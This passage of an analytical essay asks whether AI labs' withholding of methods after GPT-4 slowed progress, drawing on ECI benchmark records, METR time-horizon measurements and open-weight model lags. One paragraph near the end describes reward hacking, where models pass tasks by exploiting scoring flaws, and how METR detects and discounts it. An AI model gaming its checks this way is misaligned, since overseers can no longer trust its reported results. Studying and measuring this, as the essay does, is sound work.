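| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
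| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

No model released in July or August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5 in this edition, though Claude Opus 5 came within a point. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Globaia.

The index always scores GPT-5 at 150, so the growth rate since its release can be calculated from the November score alone. The record rose 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, or about 19 a year. Epoch AI had extended its earlier trend to mid-November and given a 90% interval of 164 to 174 for the next record, so Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was at the top of the expected range. One model isn't enough to establish that the trend has changed, but the result is consistent with a finding by METR, an independent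 evaluator, that progress inside Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025.

### The slow stretch after GPT-4

GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scored only 2.6 points higher. Nearly all of that gain came in the last two and a half months, because Claude 3 Opus had raised the record by just 0.3 points in February 2024. The second table gives the rate of improvement for this period and later ones.

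| Period | Gain in ECI | Length | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.6 points | 14 months | 2.2 a year |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, leaving out reasoning models | 8.8 points | 9½ months | 11 a year |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | 13.4 points | 11 months | 15 a year |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 12.5 points | 10 months | 15 a year |

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models up to GPT-4.5. The first rises 14 points a year and the second rises 6. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, scores rose about a sixth as fast as the reasoning-model line. The 6-point figure averages a nearly flat year and a much faster one.

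Models without reasoning training began improving quickly before they could have learned from reasoning models. The version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google released in late September 2024 scored 132.7, almost 4 points more than GPT-4o, released four months earlier. OpenAI had released its reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini only 12 days before Google's release.

The slow stretch is real, but how slow it was is uncertain. If the errors in the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the 90% interval for the gain runs from −3 to 8 points. Even a gain of 8 points would be only 7 a year, half the later rate. The gain also depends on the starting point. OpenAI released a second version of GPT-4 in June 2023, which scored 121.9, more than 4 points below the March version. Measured from that score, the gain over the same 14 months would be 6.9 points, or about 6 a year.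 The figure of 122 in the November edition also suggests a milder slow stretch.

### Two searches for an acceleration

Epoch AI first tested for a change in the pace of progress using models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It relaxed its inclusion rules to admit models from before 2023, selected the 17 that had set records, and fitted a line with a single bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one that gave the smallest errors.

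A trend line with a bend fits the record scores best when the bend falls on 8 April 2024. The record rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a speed-up that Epoch AI rounds to 90%. In repeated random resamples of the data, the later rate was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the bent line fit better than a straight one about 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the statistical criterion. The date of the bend ranged from 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release, to 19 August 2024.

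That whole range lies before the first reasoning models, which is odd if they caused the speed-up. Two features of the analysis may have put the bend too early. First, the fitted line had to be continuous, so if the record jumped in September 2024, the line could follow only by starting to climb sooner. Second, the data had a single score for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.3, dated May 2024. In the September 2026 edition, the May version scores 127.2 and the version released in September 2024 scores about 132. The earlier analysis therefore seems to have counted a gain of about 5 points four months too soon.

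Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, was a more thorough test. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI;
- METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time;
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index that it built from results on WeirdML.

For each measure, the team compared eight curves: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and all others, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that steepen over time. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A complicated curve can always be made to fit past data closely, so the team tested each one on data left out of the fit. They fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its forecast error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated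 the process. For the ECI, the first fit used models up to June 2024.

They also guarded against mistaking frequent releases for fast progress. One version of the data included only record-setting models, another included only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two others gave each day equal weight. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

The three measures other than WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the team could not determine a precise growth rate.

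Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of task. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so labs can easily reward models for being right. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

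Both studies examine a change in 2024, and neither tests whether progress slowed in March 2023. The April study's ECI data include only one model from before GPT-4, GPT-3.5. The "before" period is therefore mostly the slow stretch, which makes the later speed-up look larger. Five of the eight curves could only stay straight or steepen, so only the bent line or the separate lines could have shown a slowdown.

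Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that secrecy slowed progress a lot, and increasingly so as published research went out of date. Labs were still withholding their methods in 2025 and 2026, when secrecy should have slowed them more than in 2023, but the record score rose several times as fast as it had that year. Secrecy could still have slowed progress if reasoning models sped it up by more.

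### Whether secrecy caused the slow stretch

Something besides secrecy must have slowed the growth of the record benchmark score between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The slow period began the day OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods, and the case for open science does predict a slowdown. But the record grew 84% more slowly than it did after reasoning models appeared, and 73% more slowly than the 8.3 points a year in Epoch AI's first study. In the five-lab example, even a complete stop in algorithmic progress would have cut benchmark gains by only 41%. The slowdown also came too early for secrecy to explain it, because the research that labs had published up to 2022 was still recent.

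Labs behind the leader were also improving quickly in those months. In the same September 2026 edition, Anthropic went from 119.5 with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus less than eight months later, a rate of 11 points a year. Meta went from 113.6 with Llama 2-70B to 129.0 with Llama 3.1-405B in a year. Secrecy should have hurt these labs most. Their gains don't prove that it did them no harm, because catching up is easier than leading and Meta was training much larger models, but they do show that research had not stalled across the field.

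A smaller effect of secrecy is plausible. Anthropic took almost a year to match GPT-4 and might have done so sooner if OpenAI had published its recipe. But a copy of GPT-4 would only have equalled the record, so publication would have raised it during those months only if rivals had used the recipe to build something better.

A more likely cause is that GPT-4 was unusually strong for its release date. It led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, and the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning training puts a typical record in March 2023 at about 123. GPT-4 scored 3 points above the line, and GPT-4o scored nearly 2 points below it. The line rose about 7.4 points between the two releases, so treating GPT-4 as ahead of the trend and GPT-4o as slightly behind it accounts for almost two-thirds of the shortfall.

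Later leads were much shorter than GPT-4's. *The Decoder*'s "GPT-4's dominance lasted a year" reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. If secrecy had made GPT-4 hard to match, it should have made its successors hard to match too. But short leads for models are weak evidence that rivals had caught up with the leading lab, because a lab often replaced its own model. Between the release of o1-mini in September 2024 and that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI held the record on 596 of 635 days.

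**Chip supply.** Labs could not quickly train much larger models than GPT-4 in 2023, because the chips they were rushing to buy would not be ready for training until 2024. This fits the timing, since the record score began to rise again in the spring of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 Turbo with 2.2 × 10²⁵ and Claude 3 Opus with 1.6 × 10²⁵. It inferred the figures for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores, so they are not independent evidence for this explanation.

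If GPT-4 had already come close to full marks on the tests available in 2023, better models could not have shown improvement on them. Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by adding harder benchmarks, which still separate the models that came after GPT-4. Having too few informative tests would mostly make the early scores less certain, and the intervals for 2023 models are wide. GPT-4's interval spans 9 points, compared with 4 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Saturation is therefore a better explanation for why the depth of the slow stretch is hard to measure than for why progress was slow.

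**No new training method.** Until the first reasoning models appeared, labs trained their models much as OpenAI had trained GPT-4. One of those reasoning models, o1-mini, beat the previous record by 6.6 points, more than the record had gained in the 18 months since GPT-4. The change in training explains why the record later rose so quickly, but not why it stood still for most of a year and then began rising again before o1-mini. Models trained the old way produced that earlier rise, which suggests that GPT-4's lead and the wait for chips were the main causes of the slow stretch.

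### The missing years before GPT-4

The index's main weakness is that it has almost no record of progress from the years when labs published their methods in detail. Epoch AI normally leaves out models from before 2023 because few of them were tested on enough of the benchmarks it uses. GPT-3 is therefore missing, as is every other model from the period of open publication.

The extended data in Epoch AI's first study go back to December 2021. In that study, only four models set a record before GPT-4, and all four came out within 14 weeks.

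| Release | Model | Lab | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 |
| December 2021 | GLaM | Google | 109.0 | 89.1–116.2 |
| January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 110.0 | 93.9–127.2 |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |

The rate of progress before the GPT-4 report depends on the starting model. From Gopher to GPT-4, the record score rose 17 points a year, faster than in the era of reasoning models. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, it rose 7 points a year. With the same rough treatment of errors as before, the 90% interval for that one-year gain runs from a loss of 6 points to a rise of 20. These figures could support the claim that progress collapsed after March 2023 or that it later doubled. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 should be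 treated with caution.

No single benchmark covers both periods. On MMLU, for example, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which was 16.4 percentage points above GPT-3.5, so another gain of that size would have exceeded the maximum score of 100%.

MMLU had little room left to show further progress. Its questions have four possible answers, so guessing earns 25%. After allowing for guessing, the index's formula gives a curve through the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a slope of about 0.15 per ECI point. On that curve, a model with an ECI of 140 would score 98.2%, and one with an ECI of 150 would score 99.6%. Those 10 ECI points represent almost nine months of progress at the recent rate, but they would raise the MMLU score by only 1.4 percentage points, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide.

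Newer tests are too hard for older models. GPT-5 nano, a small model from August 2025, is about 15 points above GPT-4 on the index but solved only 8% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-4 and the models before it would probably have solved almost none. FrontierMath can therefore distinguish recent models, but it can't measure how fast progress was in 2021 or 2022.

A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's announcement on LessWrong, argued that leaving out the earlier models was a mistake and suggested adding older, saturated benchmarks to extend the series further back. That would help only if enough models had been scored on both the old and new benchmarks, because the method estimates a benchmark's difficulty from such overlaps. When Epoch AI relaxed its rules for the first study, it found only two usable models from 2019 and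 2020 and left them out.

Even with a longer record, a slowdown of the size in the five-lab example would be hard to detect. In that example, secrecy slowed benchmark gains by about 8%, so if scores now rise 14 points a year, they would have risen about 15 with open publication. Epoch AI's interval for the rate since April 2024 is 13 to 18 points a year, several times wider than that difference.

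## The length of tasks that models can complete

METR's time horizon series starts with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so it covers several years on each side of the GPT-4 report. The length of task that models can complete has grown faster since labs stopped publishing their methods. But METR tested the early and later models on different tasks, and the growth rates are too uncertain to reveal a slowdown as small as the 8% in the five-lab example.

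### From timed tasks to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out METR's method, which has four steps:

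1. People do the tasks against the clock. METR assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR had no usable time, its researchers estimated the length.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands on a computer. A scoring program gives each attempt a score, which METR converts to a pass or a fail.
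3. METR fits a curve to each model's results. The chance that the model completes a task of length t is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))). Here h is the length at which the chance is 50%, which is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.
4. METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double.

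The tasks range from a one-second multiple-choice question to projects that take a person more than a day. In a three-second task, the model must identify which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it must fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it must write custom graphics-chip code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

Models' horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter than at 50%, which implies a β of about 0.86. At that value, a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. In practice, results also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion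 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Growth before and after GPT-4

In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested 14 models. It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so their horizons come from the original tasks. The early values below are from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's original data. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Model | Release | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the enlarged set |
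|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | Not retested |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | Not retested |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36.3 seconds | Not retested |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |

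The doubling time between two models is the number of days between their releases divided by the number of times the horizon doubled. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon on the enlarged set grew 17-fold in 713 days. That is 4.1 doublings, or one every 174 days.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 197 days | 224 days, using GPT-3's original value |
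| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 211 days | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 115 days | 113 days |

The horizon grew clearly faster in 2025 than before GPT-4 on both sets of tasks. In the two years after the GPT-4 report, it grew faster than before the report on the enlarged set, but about 7% more slowly on the original tasks, which are the only ones that METR gave to both GPT-3 and GPT-4. That slowdown is close to the 8% that the five-lab example predicts. But it would disappear if GPT-4's horizon were 4.9 minutes instead of 5.4, and METR's interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes.

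Those two years also include the slow stretch in the ECI. On the enlarged set of tasks, using the same testing software as for GPT-4, METR measured a horizon of 6 minutes for GPT-4o, which came out 14 months after GPT-4. The growth between the two models implies a doubling time of 18 months. The horizon then grew to 56 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a little over nine months, doubling about every three.

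METR fits its own trend lines to all the record-setting models in a period.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row includes models from before and after the GPT-4 report, so it doesn't measure the earlier pace. On the original tasks, the horizon doubled every 210 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The last row starts near the end of the slow stretch, which makes growth look fastest. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a similar line in 2025, they had only seven frontier models from 2024 onwards and said they had low confidence in the result.

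The choice of tasks accounts for most of the difference between the 165-day and 131-day doubling times. On the enlarged set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with estimated repair times, the horizon doubled about every 70 days among 2024 models, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the repair-time estimates, which were too short for the easiest bugs and so made the weaker models look worse than they were.

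### Short tasks for early models, long tasks for later ones

METR first measured time horizons only for models from 2023 and 2024. Only two were from 2023, which made the trend very uncertain, so METR decided to add older models. GPT-3 had failed every existing task, the shortest of which took people about a minute, so METR wrote 66 questions that people answer in 1 to 30 seconds, such as which file is most likely to contain a password.

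The measured pace before GPT-4 depends almost entirely on these short questions. The table shows success rates on them and on HCAST, the set that supplied most of the original longer tasks.

| Model | Short questions | HCAST tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | Assumed to be zero |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% |

GPT-3.5 could answer nearly all the short questions but do almost none of the longer tasks. Its horizon of 36 seconds falls between the two sets, where METR had few tasks, yet that value largely determines how steady the early growth looks. The horizon doubled every 324 days from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and every 115 days from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is as fast as it grew in 2025.

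METR also timed people differently on the two sets. Its own staff answered the short questions, and the clock stopped as soon as they chose an answer. Outside contractors did the longer tasks. In the recordings METR reviewed of 5- to 15-minute tasks, the contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This makes those tasks look harder than they are and probably raises GPT-4's horizon relative to GPT-3's, which would make growth before 2023 look faster than it was.

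Another problem could make that growth look too slow. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so METR tested a replacement that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and dated it to GPT-3's launch in May 2020. If the replacement was better than the original, METR's estimate of GPT-3's horizon is too high. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason for caution about the first two years after GPT-4. His statistical study of 26 models dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,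 although both are tenfold gains.

Most of the growth from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in this easy range. The 174-day doubling time probably exaggerates how quickly models improved in those two years, and they improved very little during the slow stretch. Growth from 60 to 320 minutes was outside the easy range, so the speed-up in 2025 is better evidence of faster progress.

### Whether the series could reveal an 8% slowdown

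On the enlarged set, the horizon has grown faster since 2023 than it did before. The upper end of METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 161 days, while the estimates for the whole period up to GPT-4 are 197, 210 and 224 days. On the original tasks the interval is 129 to 211 days, so the pace could have stayed the same. Neither set supports a large slowdown.

An 8% slowdown would be hard to detect. If the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days and secrecy made it 8% longer, the horizon would have doubled every 121 days under open publication. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days includes both figures, and gains from reasoning models could also have hidden the slowdown.

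Comparing the two periods has little chance of detecting the predicted slowdown, even if nothing else changed in 2023. METR's interval implies a standard error of about 10% for the doubling time since 2023. METR gives no interval for the models up to GPT-4 alone, but if that estimate were just as precise, the difference between the two would have a standard error of 10% × √2, or about 15%. The predicted slowdown is only about half as large, so a test like the one for training efficiency would detect it about 9% of the time.

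A slowdown would have an 80% chance of being detected only if the doubling time lengthened by about half, for example from six months to nine. That would be a one-third drop in pace, which is larger than the 28% drop in the worst case of the five-lab table.

The true chance of detection is lower still, because METR's intervals leave out the error that comes from having only three models before GPT-4. The intervals reflect how much the results would change with a different selection of tasks or another round of attempts. In a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

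Even models that clearly differ in ability can be hard to tell apart by their horizons. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical essay, gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was obviously more capable than GPT-4 but has an interval that overlaps heavily with GPT-4's. Kwa and colleagues partly answer this by noting that if METR happens to choose easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together, so the trend is more reliable than any single value. This helps less when comparing progress before and after March 2023, because errors in the short questions mostly affect models before GPT-4, while errors in the longer tasks mostly affect GPT-4 and its successors.

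### The correction of March 2026 and later updates

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalised steep curves and so made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. The strongest models pass most of the tasks, so their results give little evidence of the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%. A shallower curve puts this length, the model's horizon, higher. METR (2026) found that removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

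The correction weakens the evidence for a speed-up only a little. If it cut Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time between them would rise from 113 to 130 days. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg quotes METR's results file, which covers models up to April 2026. The doubling time was then about 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023, both slightly shorter than in January.

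Other choices matter more for the newest models. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at just under 12 hours. When it left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine learning tasks. At a doubling time of 131 days, the gap equals about three months of growth. In the five-lab example, labs would be behind schedule by the same amount after three years of secrecy.

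METR was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models, and its progress report for February described the enlarged set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. As of September, METR had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it advises readers not to treat the series as a complete record of the most capable models.

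METR published a replacement on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added evidence on tasks that matter for AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The longer tasks should improve estimates for the newest models, but they can't improve the comparison with the years before GPT-4, because GPT-3 already failed every task longer than a minute.

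### Software tasks, messy work and cheating

Time horizons mostly describe software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The November update suggests that models are weaker when a task calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether progress was slower on messier tasks. They rated each of the longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as unclear scoring or a risk of irreversible mistakes. For a given length, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 points on both the tidier and the messier tasks. No task had more than 8 of the features, but Kwa and colleagues thought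 that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15, so progress on work like that could have been slower.

Measurements from inside the labs may eventually show whether progress slowed. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, OpenAI's data on its own research work show much shorter horizons than METR's chart would suggest, and much slower growth between June and October. These data cover only a few months, long after labs stopped publishing, so they can't show whether the pace changed in 2023.

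The newest horizons also depend on how METR treats cheating. A model may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which is called reward hacking. METR searches for such attempts with software and by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. If they rejected enough passes to cut a model's success rate on tasks at its horizon from 50% to 40%, a β of 0.86 implies that the horizon would fall by about 38%, again roughly three months of growth. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that cheating did not meaningfully affect their results. By January 2026 METR was removing or changing tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the scoring decisions behind a horizon from late 2025 may differ from those behind GPT-4's.

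## How far the unpublished methods spread anyway

Secrecy can slow the field only if withheld methods stay inside the labs that developed them. Training compute, efficiency, benchmark scores and task length show no large slowdown after 2023, and one possible reason is that rivals learned the methods anyway. Outsiders can't observe ideas passing between labs, but they can measure how long other developers took to match a new model, and that interval has become much shorter since labs stopped publishing.

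### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-R1

The table gives the time between three OpenAI models and the first comparable model that anyone could download.

| OpenAI model | Method | Comparable open-weight model | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Published | BLOOM, July 2022 | 26 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Withheld | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Withheld | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

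GPT-3 should have been the easiest to copy, because OpenAI had described how it trained the model. This helped EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, which based its training settings on GPT-3's because it lacked the resources to search for its own. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, about a ninth of GPT-3's size, in February 2022, after more than a year of mostly part-time work.

But the 26 months mainly reflect how long it took a well-funded group to decide to build an open copy and give it away. The Israeli company AI21 Labs was already selling access to a 178-billion-parameter model in August 2021, 15 months after GPT-3. Meta released OPT-175B, which matched GPT-3 in size, in May 2022, though only to approved researchers. Meta's training log for the model covers about 11 weeks.

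How long open models took to match GPT-4 depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek-V2 caught up because its ECI score of 125 was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-4's 126. In *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Ihle (2025) also found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the coding benchmark WeirdML. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 was the first to do so.

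OpenAI said it had trained o1-preview with reinforcement learning, but it withheld the details of the method and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, with a paper describing its method. According to Epoch AI, R1 matched the full version of o1, presumably at a fraction of the development cost. Ihle called R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but found that it had not fully caught up.

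DeepSeek may not have needed OpenAI's unpublished methods. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, published a report on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the day R1 came out. Both labs may already have been working on similar methods. But o1-preview at least showed them that the approach worked, which a lab reveals whenever it releases a model, however little it publishes.

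### Money and chips

Money and chips also became much more plentiful, so the shrinking intervals don't show that secrecy makes copying easier. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips has doubled every 10 months since 2020. At that rate, it grew about 49-fold in the 56 months between GPT-3 and R1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including its base model, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13 times as much as GPT-3. Relative to the world's supply of Nvidia chips, R1's training was therefore only about a quarter as large as GPT-3's.

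The developers who copied GPT-3 also started with less than DeepSeek had when it built R1. They had to write training software and assemble a dataset before they could begin, and in 2020 few investors wanted to pay for a giant language model. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, released less than a month before R1. It needed to add the reasoning training, which took much less compute than training the base model. By then, the success of ChatGPT had given many companies a reason to follow OpenAI closely.

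A fair test would compare two equally demanding models released at about the same time, one with a published method and one without, but no such pair exists. One withheld method kept its originator ahead of other labs for at most four months, the time until R1, though we can't tell whether publishing it would have cut that to two.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI has tracked how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its October 2025 estimate was 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), which it rounded to three. It put the average lag for January to May 2026 at four months.

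The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models on cyber attack and defence skills, reported in July 2026 that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates for cyber skills and for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In June 2026, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to measure how long GLM-5.2 took to match GPT-5.4, a closed model.

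| Estimate | Period | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Combined benchmarks | 4, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
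| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The rise in the lag from 3.5 to 4 months is too small to be meaningful. The new figure is well within the old one's interval, and Epoch AI calculated the two differently. In 2025 it averaged the lag across levels of ability. In 2026 it found, for each day, the most recent date when that day's best open model would have matched the best closed model. It counted a match if the open model beat the closed one in at least 5% of random resamples of the data. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew from four months to six, an increase four times as large as the rise from 3.5 to 4 months.

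Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how the stricter rule works. Its score of 151.6 beat every closed model released before Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier, on 18 November 2025. No open model had scored higher by the end of Epoch AI's study on 28 May, so the lag had grown to more than six months. It would drop again when a higher-scoring open model came out. An average over only five months of data therefore depends heavily on where in this cycle the data begin and end.

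The two studies are easier to compare by the gap in scores, which was 7 points in the first (90% interval from 0 to 14) and 8 points in the second (interval from 7 to 11). At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, closer to the strict estimate than to the headline figure.

Both headline figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed labs sometimes keep their best models unreleased. However, AISI's estimate of the lag fell during 2026, although Epoch AI's October estimate for cyber skills is at the upper end of AISI's range. Together, the estimates put open models about three to seven months behind, with no clear evidence that the lag is growing.

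### Similar scores with much less compute

The open developers stayed this close with far less compute than some closed labs. Alibaba and xAI both released reasoning models in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's updated Qwen3-235B took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a hundredth as much as xAI's Grok 4. In the May 2026 edition of the ECI, Grok 4 scored 147.4 and Qwen3-235B scored 145.8. Alibaba described its methods in detail and xAI did not, but any methods xAI withheld gave it no obvious advantage per unit of compute.

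OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is a closer comparison. It came out less than two weeks after the Qwen model and took almost the same amount of compute to train, 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI could have used everything it had learned in private, yet gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, five points below Alibaba's model. The intervals overlap, and OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model that rivals could take apart. Alibaba may also have tuned its model more closely to the benchmarks. Even so, the result would be surprising if OpenAI's unpublished methods were far ahead of what Alibaba knew.

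Distillation from a larger model, which these compute figures leave out, could also account for part of Alibaba's efficiency.

### How ideas leave a lab

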